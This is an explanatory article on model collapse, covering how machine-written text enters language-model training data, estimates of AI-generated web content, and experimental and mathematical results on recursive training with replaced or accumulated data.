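# Training language models on AI-generated data: unpredictable effects, harms to people and professional responsibility

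## How text written by models becomes training data

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Developers train it on an enormous amount of text. People wrote nearly all the text used to train early models, but models now write web pages, computer code and answers to questions, and some of this output ends up in the training data for later models. Researchers call text or other data that a model produced synthetic data when it is used to train a model.

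Machine-written text is appealing largely because it is cheap and plentiful, but its effects on the models that learn from it are hard to predict. A model may pick up another model's mistakes or mannerisms, and the process can repeat. In each round, called a generation, a model learns from data and then writes text that helps train its successor. Researchers call deterioration over many generations model collapse, though they define the term in several ways.

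### Training, sampling and the tail

Training begins with pretraining, in which software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. After each prediction, a training algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the correct token more probable. Training sets usually contain between 200 billion and 20 trillion tokens, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026).

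After this stage, the model can continue a piece of text but makes a poor assistant. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, specific dataset, such as a collection of questions with good answers. In a related method, reinforcement learning, they score the model's own answers and train it to give more of the kinds of answer that score highly.

To write, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Together, these tokens and their probabilities form a distribution. The software picks a token at random according to the probabilities, which is called sampling, then adds it to the text and repeats the process. If the text so far is "For breakfast she had a bowl of", a model might give "cereal" a probability of 40%, "porridge" 25%, and "congee", an East Asian rice dish, 0.4%. "Congee" is in the tail of the distribution, among the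 items that are each rare. Unusual words, uncommon diseases and minority dialects are in the tail of most collections of text.

A rare item can be missing from a dataset by chance alone. If an item has probability *p*, the probability that it never appears in *n* independent draws is (1 − *p*)^*n*. An item with a probability of one in a thousand therefore has about a 61% chance of being absent from a dataset of 500 independent samples.

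Developers' sampling settings can make unlikely outputs even rarer. Most systems have a setting called temperature, *T*. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures favour outputs that were already likely. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, sampled answers at a temperature of 0.6. At that setting, the odds of cereal against congee would rise from 100 to 1 to roughly 2,150 to 1. Training data collected from the resulting text would mention congee much less often than the model's original probabilities imply.

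### Routes into the training set

Web scraping, the automatic copying of web pages, unintentionally brings model output into training data. The usual starting point is Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that holds over 300 billion pages and grows by 3 to 5 billion a month, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*. DeepSeek states in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it pretrained its V3 base model on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic data. It noticed, however, that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and it acknowledged that V3 may have acquired knowledge from those models indirectly.

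Developers filter Common Crawl's archive before training on it, so a page's presence there does not prove that any model learned from it. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tracked pages made by Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in a maze of machine-generated nonsense. Two of Common Crawl's crawls had captured 36 of these pages. The researchers searched the more than 443 million documents from those crawls in FineWeb, a public training dataset, and found one of the pages. A language filter had scored it as English with a confidence of 0.985, although it was meaningless text from a simple word-chaining program. Fluent text from a modern language model has fewer flaws for such filters to detect, so presumably more of it gets through.

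Developers also add synthetic data deliberately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by over 100 experts, notes that synthetic data is making the later stages of training less labour-intensive. Developers can also use it in pretraining by having a model rewrite web pages in a more useful form. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compared several ways to do this. In one, a Llama 3.2 model from Meta turned web text into tutorials, producing about 10.5 million documents.

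Distillation is a more direct form of copying. Developers train one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher, which is usually larger and more capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable students on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. Developers need only the teacher's answers, not its weights, so one company can distil another company's model.

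A developer can also use its own models' outputs in later training. *DeepSeek* (2025), a review of the company's models, describes how DeepSeek collected 600,000 reasoning examples from an intermediate version of R1. The developers kept the samples that passed a check by fixed rules or, where no rule applied, by V3. The review also says that an older model, V2.5, supplied the non-reasoning examples for V3's fine-tuning, and *DeepSeek-R1* says that R1 drew on V3's non-reasoning data. Text written by V2.5 therefore seems to have been used to train both V3 and R1.

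Chat logs are another source of model-written text, since they contain the model's replies as well as the user's questions. European Union law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* lists scraped data, synthetic data and user data, including people's interactions with the developer's models, as separate entries. The summary will make deliberate use of model-written text easier to see, but it is less likely to help with accidental use, because a model-written page that a crawler picked up would presumably count as scraped data.

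### How much of the web models have written

The Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, published *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* in August 2026. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) took 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026, or 490,000 pages in all. They ran the text through Open Pangram, a detector that scores each document from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI-generated), and counted every page that scored 0.2 or more.

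In the July 2026 sample, which includes many pages older than any chatbot, 10% of pages showed signs of AI authorship. Among pages with a publication date after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the share was 35%. In the 2026 samples, the detector flagged about 10% of .com pages but only about 1% of pages on the .edu and .gov domains of American universities and government bodies.

The 35% should be treated with some caution because it is based only on pages with a machine-readable publication date. According to the Pew Research Center's methodology, only 10% to 15% of pages have one, and these are not a random subset of the web. For July 2026, that leaves at most about 1,500 pages, before removing those that predate ChatGPT. News sites and blogs are probably over-represented among the dated pages. Pew does point out that *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal,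 Alam and colleagues, 2026) used a different method and also found 35% for newly published websites.

The detector makes mistakes in both directions. It flagged around 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, almost all of which people must have written. Pew reports about the same rate for .edu and .gov pages in 2026, and the .gov figure rests on about five flagged pages out of 669, so these figures show little more than that the rates are low. Pew also ran 62,370 pages through Pangram's commercial detector, and the two detectors agreed in 96% of cases. Two detectors that label nearly every page human will agree most of the time anyway. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and runs from 0 for chance-level agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.61.

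Text that a person wrote and a model then edited is harder to classify. In Pangram's own tests, its open detector separated purely human from purely AI text almost without error, but it misclassified about one document in ten when the tests included AI-edited text. Detectors also undercount AI text written to imitate a particular author. When Epoch AI, a research group, tested the commercial version, it flagged none of the 495 human passages, but it missed 10% of the AI passages that imitated a particular author's style and 25% of those in scientific writing.

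In a newer study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) report much higher numbers. They analysed 5.1 million Common Crawl pages in many languages with Open Pangram and, for pages in English, a second detector. They corrected for the detectors' error rates, which they estimated partly from crawls made before 2022. They estimate that about 24% of all pages and 32.8% of English-only pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. They criticise Pew for reporting the raw share that a single detector flagged.

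| Domain | Bestvater and colleagues: flagged English-language pages, 2026 samples | Visokay and colleagues: corrected estimate, all languages, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 9.4% | 29.5% |
| .org | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| .edu | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| .gov | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Missed detections alone probably do not explain the gap. On one benchmark, Open Pangram caught 72% of fully AI-generated English text. If it did equally well on Pew's pages and wrongly flagged 1% of human ones, a measured share of 10% would mean a true share of about 13%, still far from 33%. Differences in how the pages were prepared may also contribute, though it is unclear how much. Visokay and colleagues stripped out menus and other boilerplate and dropped pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, while Pew used the whole body text. Pew's 10% is best read as closer to a lower bound than to a best estimate. Both studies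 find that the share is rising and that .com pages have far more AI-generated text than university or government pages.

### Three ways an effect can be hard to anticipate

People usually judge responsibility for harm partly by whether someone could have foreseen it. There are three reasons why a developer using synthetic data might be unable to foresee harm.

Ordinary test scores may not show the effect, because they are averages and rare cases barely change them. A standard score for language models is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts real text it has not seen before. Lower is better, and a model that gives every correct token a probability of one in twenty has a perplexity of 20. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the name of a rare disease, and that the probability the model gives to those tokens falls to a hundredth of what it was. Perplexity rises only from 20 to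 about 20.01. A separate test on rare diseases would expose the problem, but only if somebody thought to run it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a broader "evaluation gap", in which results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice.

Inspecting the data may not reveal it either, just as tap water with lead in it can look, smell and taste clean. Developers do examine their training data, but they mostly look for things they already know how to describe. For example, *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* searched its synthetic documents for any run of ten words that also occurred in a test question. This search catches leaked test questions, but it would not catch a property of the text that nobody had thought to define, or one that no reader could recognise on the page. Finding lead in water takes a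 chemical test, and the nearest equivalent for training data is to train a model on it and measure what changes.

Some effects appear only after several generations of models. A carpenter who marks each new fence board from the one just finished, rather than from the original pattern, may make every board a millimetre longer than the last. Nobody would notice the difference between neighbouring boards, but the twentieth would be two centimetres too long. A developer who compares a new model only with its immediate predecessor would miss the same kind of gradual error. The remedy is to keep the original data and measure every generation against it. This is easy enough in a laboratory, but on the open web successive generations may belong to different companies, as with the OpenAI answers in DeepSeek's web pages, and then no single developer can see the whole sequence.

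## Nine generations of a model trained on its own text

Most research on model collapse goes back to an experiment in *The Curse of Recursion* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a substitute for those articles, trained a second model on the substitute, and repeated this for nine generations. By the end, the models were much worse at predicting real Wikipedia text, and some of their writing was nonsense. *Nature* published a revised version of the paper in July 2024 as *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. The researchers first called the effect "model dementia", but dropped the name after feedback that it trivialised the illness.

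"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" defines model collapse as a process in which the output of one generation of models pollutes the training data of the next. In early collapse, a model loses information about the tails of the original distribution. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and usually varies much less.

### The experiment

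The researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a Meta model with about 125 million weights, on WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, gave the model each block in turn and had it write the next 64 tokens. These continuations formed a synthetic dataset as large as the original, which they used to train the next model. The prompts came from the real articles in every generation, so each generation still used some human writing. A model that made no errors would have reproduced the articles. The researchers ran the experiment five times with different random seeds.

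The researchers generated the text with five-way beam search instead of ordinary sampling. Beam search keeps the five most probable partial continuations, extends each by a token, keeps the best five again, and eventually outputs the most probable one. This process isn't random, so the same model and prompt always give the same text.

Before any fine-tuning, OPT-125m had a perplexity of 115 on the test articles. Fine-tuning on real articles brought this down to 34. In the main version of the experiment, later generations were trained on none of the original text, and their perplexity was 20 to 28 points higher, at roughly 54 to 62. This is much worse than 34 but still far better than 115, so the later models had learned something about Wikipedia from machine-written text alone. In a second version, the researchers mixed a random 10% of the original data into each generation's training set,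 and performance fell only slightly. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* notes that early studies of such loops largely assumed that new data replace old data, although on the web old and new data more plausibly accumulate.

The experiment's best-known outputs continue a passage about who designed England's medieval parish churches. The text from the model trained on real articles stayed on architecture, although it dated one 18th-century church to the late 19th century. The next generation's text mentioned a St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires. The fifth generation's text listed two dozen languages, and the ninth's listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Because the researchers chose this example, it illustrates the deterioration but does not measure it.

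The researchers also scored all the generated passages with the model trained on real articles. Later generations produced more predictable passages, to which this first model gave a high probability, and more bizarre ones, which it would almost never have produced.

Much of the generated text repeated itself, and the researchers tested whether this repetition was causing the decline. They reran the loop with a penalty that discouraged the software from repeating tokens. Perplexity was double the original level, so suppressing repetition did not prevent the decline. However, the test does not isolate the effect of repetition, because the penalty also pushed the software towards less probable continuations, which distorts the training data in its own way.

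### Three sources of error

Shumailov and colleagues trace the decline to three kinds of error. The main one is statistical error, which occurs because each generation learns from a limited sample of the previous model's output, and a sample never matches its source exactly. Even when they drew ten million random numbers from a bell curve centred on zero, their estimate of the centre was off by about 0.0002.

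Expressivity error arises when a model cannot represent the data's true shape. If the data have two humps and the model can only draw one, it will be wrong however much data it gets. Approximation error comes from the learning procedure, for example from a bias in the training algorithm, and would remain even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model. The preprint listed only two sources of error, and the researchers added the learning procedure as a separate category in the Nature version.

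On its own, expressivity error does damage only in the first generation, because after that the data already have a shape that the model can represent. Each generation adds new statistical error. The errors can also interact, since a more flexible model may either correct for noise in its sample or learn the noise and pass it on.

### How rare items disappear

Statistical error is the easiest of the three to calculate. The simplest possible model counts how often each item occurs in its training data and produces items in the same proportions. If the next dataset contains *M* = 1000 random samples from this model, an item with probability *q* = 1/1000 has a (1 − *q*)^*M* chance of being missing, or about 37%. Once the item is missing, the next model gives it a probability of zero, and it cannot return. A neural network never gives a word a probability of exactly zero, so a real language model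 could in principle produce the word again, though perhaps extremely rarely.

If the item survives, it may appear once, twice or three times, and the next model learns its frequency from that count. Nothing pulls the count back towards its original value, so it varies randomly from one generation to the next until it reaches zero.

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how long this takes. If a rare item occurs *c* times in the original data, the chance that it has vanished after *k* generations is close to exp(−*c* × *g*ₖ). Here *g*₁ is 1, and each later value follows from the one before: *g*ₖ₊₁ = 1 − exp(−*g*ₖ). Applying the formula to large datasets of constant size gives these figures:

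| Occurrences in the original data | Lost after 1 generation | Lost after 9 generations | Lost after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 83% | 98% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 15% | 82% |
| 100 | almost 0% | almost 0% | 14% |

A word that occurs once will probably be gone within nine generations, and the time to lose a word is roughly proportional to how often it occurred at the start. Suresh and colleagues' formula fitted well when they tested it on WikiText-2, using simple models that predict each word from counts of short word sequences and generating a million tokens per generation.

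Shumailov and colleagues give a different figure, 1 − *q*, which is the chance of losing the item if the loop runs forever. For the same item this is 99.9%. Averaged over many repetitions of the loop, the item's share of the data stays at *q*. But any single loop stops changing only when every sample is the same item, so our item must end with a share of either one or zero. For the average to stay at *q*, the item must take over in a fraction *q* of the loops and vanish from the rest. By the same argument, a word that makes up 60% of the data has a 40% chance of eventually disappearing. However, reaching this end state takes roughly as many generations as there are samples, on the order of a million generations for a million samples, so the figure is of little use for predicting what happens in nine.

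### A bell curve that narrows

Something similar happens to quantities such as heights or test scores. Suppose they follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), which is fully described by its mean and its variance, a measure of spread. We draw *n* = 100 samples, estimate the mean and variance from them, draw 100 new samples from the estimated curve, and repeat.

The usual estimate of the variance is right on average, so the expected variance stays the same however many generations we run. In any one run, though, each estimate is a little too high or too low. Each generation multiplies the previous variance by a random factor, which is a chi-squared variable with 99 degrees of freedom divided by 99. This factor averages 1 and typically differs from it by about 14%. A rise and a fall of the same percentage don't cancel out. For example, a 14% rise and a 14% fall multiply the variance by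 1.14 × 0.86, or about 0.98, which is a loss of 2% over two generations, or about 1% each.

More precisely, the logarithm of the factor averages about −1/99, so the typical variance halves in about 69 generations (99 × ln 2). The expected variance can stay constant because a few runs end up with a very large variance, which offsets the decrease in many others.

The mean also drifts. With 100 samples, each estimate of the mean is typically off by a tenth of a standard deviation, and the next generation starts from that mistaken value. After nine generations, the curve's centre is typically about 0.3 standard deviations from where it began. The steps get smaller as the curve narrows, and the curve eventually settles as a thin spike away from the original mean. When Suresh and colleagues simulated 25 runs with 100 samples per generation, the spread always shrank towards zero, but the means ended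 up in different places. Shumailov and colleagues proved that, for data with many dimensions, the variance goes to zero with probability one while the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit.

Sampling error reduces variance slowly. With 100 samples per generation, the typical variance falls by only about 9% over nine generations, and with a million samples per generation it would take nearly 700,000 generations to halve. Sampling error alone is therefore a poor explanation for why a model's text changed from churches to jackrabbits in nine generations.

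### The effect of beam search

The calculations above assume that each generation learns from random samples of the previous model's output, but beam search consistently favours the most probable text. It therefore removes unlikely words systematically, whereas random sampling would lose them only by chance. This makes the language experiment a weaker test of the theory than it first appears.

Beam search was also an odd choice for writing articles. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) had already reported that it produces generic, repetitive text, even with the largest version of GPT-2 then tested. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), developers have now largely abandoned beam search for conversation and creative writing.

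Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, measured how much the method of choosing each token matters. They ran a similar loop on WikiText-2 with two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, and compared six methods. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Pure sampling draws at random from all tokens. Top-k sampling draws only from the 50 most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling draws from the smallest group of tokens whose combined probability reaches 95%.

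| Method | GPT-2 perplexity after nine generations (start: 29) | SmolLM2 perplexity after nine generations (start: 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 83 | 90 |
| Beam search | 78 | 89 |
| Pure sampling | 59 | 15 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 45 | 24 |
| Top-k sampling | 48 | 19 |
| Nucleus sampling | 49 | 22 |

Beam search and greedy decoding did by far the most damage, and Drayson and colleagues left both out of their later experiments because of the "unrealistic collapse" they caused. The text was already poor before the loop began. With beam search, the first SmolLM2 model's output scored about 7 on a 100-point measure of varied wording, compared with 89 for the human articles.

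The other methods are not safe either. Pure sampling barely affected SmolLM2, but it doubled GPT-2's perplexity and made its output extremely varied and quite unlike human writing. Lowering the temperature slightly, to 0.9, cut the variety of both models' text by about 70%. Small sampling biases can evidently build up quickly when repeated in every generation.

The original experiment has two other limits. OPT-125m is tiny by current standards, and the researchers only fine-tuned it. In the preprint, they acknowledged that fine-tuned models showed only early signs of collapse. They argued in Nature that the same experiments would be easy to run on larger models trained from scratch, but they decided against it because of the carbon emissions. Drayson and colleagues also fine-tuned small models, so their work does not address these limits.

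### Random numbers that repeat

Liu and Han (2026) showed in *Break Step* that fixing the random seed can cause rapid deterioration in a training loop, a cause unrelated to the model or its training data. A seed is the starting value from which a computer generates random numbers, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. Researchers often fix it so that others can reproduce their results.

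They used vLLM, a popular program for running language models. To choose a token, vLLM gives every token in the vocabulary a random number, which averages 1, and picks the token with the highest ratio of probability to random number. A very small random number therefore favors a token. If a user sends a batch of prompts with a single seed, every text in the batch gets the same random numbers at the same positions, so the same tokens are favored at each position in every text.

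Suppose a word has a probability of 20% at some position and is assigned the number 0.05. Liu and Han's formula, exp(−*x*(1 − *p*)/*p*), gives it about an 82% chance of being chosen, averaged over the numbers that other words might be assigned. No single text looks unusual, but the batch contains that word far too often, and the next model learns to favour it. If training raises its probability to 50% and the same seed is used again, its chance of being chosen rises to about 95%.

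The researchers ran loops in which each model continued 4,200 Wikipedia prompts, and they kept 2,100 of the continuations for training. They measured the share of four-word sequences that were unique, so a lower number means more repetition. For a model called StableLM-2-1.6B, they tried all four combinations of sharing and repeating the random numbers:

| Shared across the batch? | Repeated in every generation? | Unique four-word sequences: start | After three generations |
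|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 98% | 15% |
| Yes | No | 98% | 96% |
| No | Yes | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| No | No | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The rapid loss occurred only when both conditions were met. In four of the loops that met them, a single phrase appeared in at least 99% of the texts by the third generation. Changing the seeds afterwards only partly reduced the repetition. When the researchers gave each prompt its own seed, the third-generation StableLM-2-1.6B still used its dominant phrase in 46% of its texts. The models had learned a phrase that began as an accident of the random number generator.

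Seven of the eight models lost most of their variety with a shared, repeating seed and kept nearly all of it with separate seeds. With separate seeds, five of the eight drifted slowly, much as the theory predicts, but three became incoherent within three generations for reasons Liu and Han did not establish. One of the three, Granite-3.3-2B, ended up writing strings of brackets and punctuation while still scoring close to 100% for unique sequences. Most of the experiments used one chain per condition, and the rapid loss did not appear in tests at a temperature of 0.7.

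This mechanism cannot directly explain the jackrabbits, since beam search uses no random numbers. In both cases, though, the software applied the same bias in every generation, so the bias accumulated, whereas random errors would partly have cancelled out. Liu and Han also found signs of seed sharing in another group's published data from a study of Gemma-2-27B, a much larger Google model. In one round, three quarters of the texts were copies that occurred 54 to 60 times each. Liu and Han could not tell how much this had affected the other group's results.

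### What happens to the language

Perplexity does not show which words and kinds of sentence are disappearing. Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023) studied this directly in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, running OPT-350M through six generations on three tasks: summarising news, writing scientific abstracts and writing stories. One of their measures was the share of three-word sequences that were unique. For abstracts, it was 75% in human writing, 48% in the first model's output and 30% in the sixth's. For stories, the figures were 71%, 44% and 39%.

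Much of the loss therefore happened in the first step from human to machine writing, before any model had been trained on another's output. Guo and colleagues conclude that creative tasks suffer most. Sentence structure in the stories supports this, since its variety fell by more than half between the first and sixth generations. But after the first generation, the stories lost a smaller proportion of their unique three-word sequences than the abstracts or the news summaries did. Variety of meaning hardly changed in any task.

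Scientists in this field often end an abstract with a link to their code, and after a few generations the model was filling its abstracts with one link after another. Meanwhile, the models' perplexity, which the researchers used to check how well each model fitted its training data, improved from 13.4 to 2.2. The models fitted their data better because the data had become more predictable. When the researchers discarded the 20% of story text that an automatic check rated least grammatical, variety fell even faster.

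These experiments used random sampling, but with settings that favour likely words, especially for news summaries. Those settings may have caused some of the decline, as a temperature of 0.9 did in Drayson and colleagues' work.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, used larger models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, and ran them for ten generations of 50,000 passages each. They compared the results with research on iterated learning, in which each person learns an invented language from what the previous person produced. Human learners in such chains tend to smooth out irregularities, and the models did too. Irregular English verb forms fell by 42.7%, and rare ones disappeared first. "Wringed" had replaced "wrung" by the third generation, while "went" largely survived to the tenth.

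Grammatical constructions followed the same pattern. The rarest quarter of constructions kept 32% of their entropy, a standard measure of variety, while the most common quarter kept 88%. Rhetorical questions and sentences such as "It was Mary who left" disappeared after about four generations on average, while basic sentence structures lasted nearly nine. Simple tail loss would also make rare forms disappear first, so this result alone does not require a theory of cultural evolution. Stronger evidence for such a theory is that the rate of loss at different frequencies closely matched a curve from human language data.

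The researchers measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. For LLaMA-2-7B, this score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 over the first three generations, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth, so a developer who checked only the first few generations would have recorded an improvement.

### Could developers have foreseen it?

They could have foreseen the general effect. Elementary statistics gives the chance that a sample will miss a rare item, and it was publicly known by 2019 that beam search tends to produce repetitive text. Research on iterated learning had also produced a proof in 2007, recounted by Guo, Wu and Yiu, that a chain of idealised learners ends up reflecting the learners' own biases, whatever the first one was taught. It would have been much harder to predict how quickly a particular model would deteriorate, or that it would end up writing about jackrabbits.

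The seed problem was harder to anticipate. vLLM's guide to reproducible results does not cover sharing a seed across prompts, and no test on a single prompt can reveal the fault in a model that has not yet been through the loop. A developer could easily find it by comparing the openings of many texts, but would first need a reason to compare them.

Shumailov told Science News, in *Here's why turning to AI to train future AIs*, that large AI companies monitor their data for changes and would catch such problems early, so their users are unlikely to notice model collapse. People who build smaller models are more at risk. This is an expert's judgement about company practice, and the experiment did not test it. The judgement also assumes that a company still has human-written text to compare its models against.

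## The same loop when the original data are kept

In the main version of the OPT-125m experiment, each new dataset replaced the old one, whereas on the web, old and new text accumulate. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared the two cases in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, published in April 2024. Their language models got worse when synthetic text replaced the old text, but not when it was added to the old text.

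Six months later, another group reported that as little as 1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. This result and the earlier one can both be true because the two groups compared their models with different baselines.

### Stories for small children

Gerstgrasser and colleagues used very small models so that they could train a new one from scratch in every generation. One was a GPT-2 model with 9 million weights, and the others were Llama 2 models with 12, 42 and 125 million. The training text was TinyStories, a collection of stories at a kindergarten reading level, about 470 million tokens long. Each trained model wrote a new collection of the same size. The researchers then either replaced the previous text with the new text or added the new text to it, and trained a new model on the result.

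They reported loss, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity. Converted back to perplexity, their results were:

| Model | Sampling temperature | First generation | Fourth generation, data accumulated | Fourth generation, data replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million weights | 1.0 | 6.2 | 5.7 | 10.9 |
| GPT-2, 9 million weights | 0.3 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 337 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 1.0 | 7.8 | 7.0 | 15.2 |
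| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.0 | 6.7 | 5.8 | 12.4 |
| Llama 2, 125 million | 1.0 | 5.5 | 4.9 | 9.3 |

Every model got worse under replacement and slightly better under accumulation. A low temperature made the damage from replacement much worse. By the tenth generation, the GPT-2 model's perplexity was about 19,000 at a temperature of 0.3, compared with 18 at 1. Even at the higher temperature, the largest Llama model was writing non-words such as "possibilitant" by the eighth generation.

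Accumulation gives later models more text to train on, so the researchers tested whether quantity alone explained the difference. They grew the replaced dataset at the same rate as the accumulated one, but filled it entirely with text from the latest model. The GPT-2 model's perplexity still rose, from 6.2 to 8.8 by the fourth generation. The larger dataset slowed the decline but did not prevent it, so most of the protection must have come from the older text.

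Accumulation probably improved the models because it gave them more data. Each model went through its data only once, so a dataset four times as large also meant four times as much training. In another run, which started with only a fifth of TinyStories, repeating the original stories worked better than adding synthetic ones. Perplexity fell from 12.9 in the first generation to 9.8 in the fourth as synthetic stories accumulated, but a model that went through the original fifth three times reached 7.3.

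GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote even the original stories in TinyStories, so the experiment shows that models can keep imitating a narrow, tidy kind of machine-written text. It is much weaker evidence that they would retain rare words, uncommon facts or minority dialects, because stories at this reading level contain few of them.

The results for accumulated text also cover only about five generations, which may be too few to reveal a slow decline. In *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning*, Marchi, Soatto and colleagues (2024) analysed a mathematical model of the loop that keeps a fixed stock of original data. They proved that at a low sampling temperature, a single output almost always ends up dominating the dataset. The original data remain but make up an ever smaller share. The GPT-2 model showed no sign of a single output taking over at a temperature of 0.3, with a perplexity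 of 5.8 in the fourth generation. However, the proof covers an unlimited number of generations and does not predict how many it takes for one output to dominate.

Accumulation worked less well for images. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained variational autoencoders, a type of image generator, on about 200,000 photographs of faces. With replacement, the models eventually produced essentially a single face. With accumulation, the error still rose, though much more slowly, and glasses and accessories seemed to vanish from the generated faces. The last model could still reproduce glasses and hats accurately when the researchers gave it a photograph of someone wearing them. A test of that ability alone would have missed how rarely the model included these details in new faces.

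The paper also discusses an earlier study in which a different image model deteriorated quickly even though data accumulated. The deterioration seemed to occur only when each generation added twice as much synthetic data as had built up so far. In a third test, on the three-dimensional shapes of drug molecules, the error stayed roughly constant over eight generations when the researchers kept the old data, as it had in the language tests.

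### Why the error levels off

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with linear regression, which fits a straight line, or its equivalent with several inputs, to data. Suppose that the price of a house depends on *d* measurements, such as its floor area and age, plus random noise with variance σ². We fit a model to *T* real houses. The model then generates a synthetic price for each house by adding fresh noise with the same variance to its prediction, and we fit the next model to these prices.

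We can measure a model's error as the average squared difference between its predictions and the prices without noise. Under the paper's assumptions, including independent, normally distributed inputs, the first model's error averages σ²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1). The error grows with more noise or more inputs and shrinks with more houses.

With replacement, each model inherits its predecessor's mistake and adds a new one of the same typical size, because the new noise is as strong as the old. The mistakes are independent, so their squares add up on average. After *n* generations, the expected error is:

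σ²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1) × *n*

With accumulation, the prices added in generation *i* make up only one part in *i* of the dataset. Their noise therefore shifts the fitted model by only 1/*i* as much, and because the error is squared, it adds only 1/*i*² as much error. Later models copy this shift but do not enlarge it. After *n* generations, the expected error is:

σ²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

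The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many generations there are. If *σ*² = 1, *d* = 10 and *T* = 100, the first model's error is 10/89, or about 0.11. After ten generations, the error is 1.12 with replacement but only 0.17 with accumulation. The last column below shows what the same formula gives for a single model trained on an equally large dataset of real prices:

| Generations | Data replaced | Data accumulated | All-real dataset as large as the accumulated one |
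|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.053 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 1.12 | 0.17 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 11.2 | 0.18 | 0.0010 |

If the dataset grows each generation but contains only the latest model's output, the error is intermediate. After *n* generations it is proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*, and it reaches 0.33 after ten. The error grows slowly but without limit, which is broadly consistent with the control experiment on TinyStories.

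In this example, accumulation prevents the error from growing without limit, but it never makes the model better than the first one, because every synthetic price comes from a model that learned from the same 100 houses. The language models did improve, presumably because they had not finished learning from their data after one pass. Linear regression finds the best fit straight away, so extra training doesn't improve it.

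Later work suggests that the bound also holds beyond linear regression. Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, extended it to a wider class of statistical models. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse or Thrive*, compared three ways of using the data in three settings, including fine-tuning language models, and confirmed that replacing all the real data causes the harm.

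Models can sometimes collapse even when the original data are kept. *When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) studies maximum likelihood, a general method that chooses the model under which the observed data are most probable. Under standard assumptions, accumulating data prevents collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero, as long as each generation has enough samples. The number needed grows only slowly with the number of generations. But Barzilai and Shamir also constructed cases that break these assumptions, in which models collapse arbitrarily quickly although all the old data remain. These cases are artificial, but the method would work well in them if all the data were real. A developer therefore cannot assume that a method that is reliable on real data will stay reliable in a loop.

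### When more data stops helping

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) makes the kind of comparison shown in the last column of the table. Developers train on ever larger datasets because error has tended to fall predictably as data grows. The researchers, from Meta and two American universities, asked what happens to this trend if a fixed share of the data is always synthetic.

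They also used linear regression, but with a single round of training. The synthetic data come from a source that follows a slightly wrong rule, and *c*² is the average squared difference between the wrong rule's answers and the true ones. If a share *p* of the data is synthetic, the fitted model ends up roughly a fraction *p* of the way from the true rule to the wrong one. Squaring this gives an error of *p*²*c*². For a large dataset of *n* observations, the total is approximately:

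σ²*d*/*n* + *p*²*c*²

More data shrink the first part but not the second, so the error levels off at the size of the second part. Dohmatob and colleagues call this strong model collapse. Suppose again that σ² = 1 and *d* = 10, and that *c*² = 1 and 10% of the data are synthetic. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 observations cuts the error only from 0.02 to about 0.01. With real data alone, the same increase would cut it from 0.01 to 0.0001.

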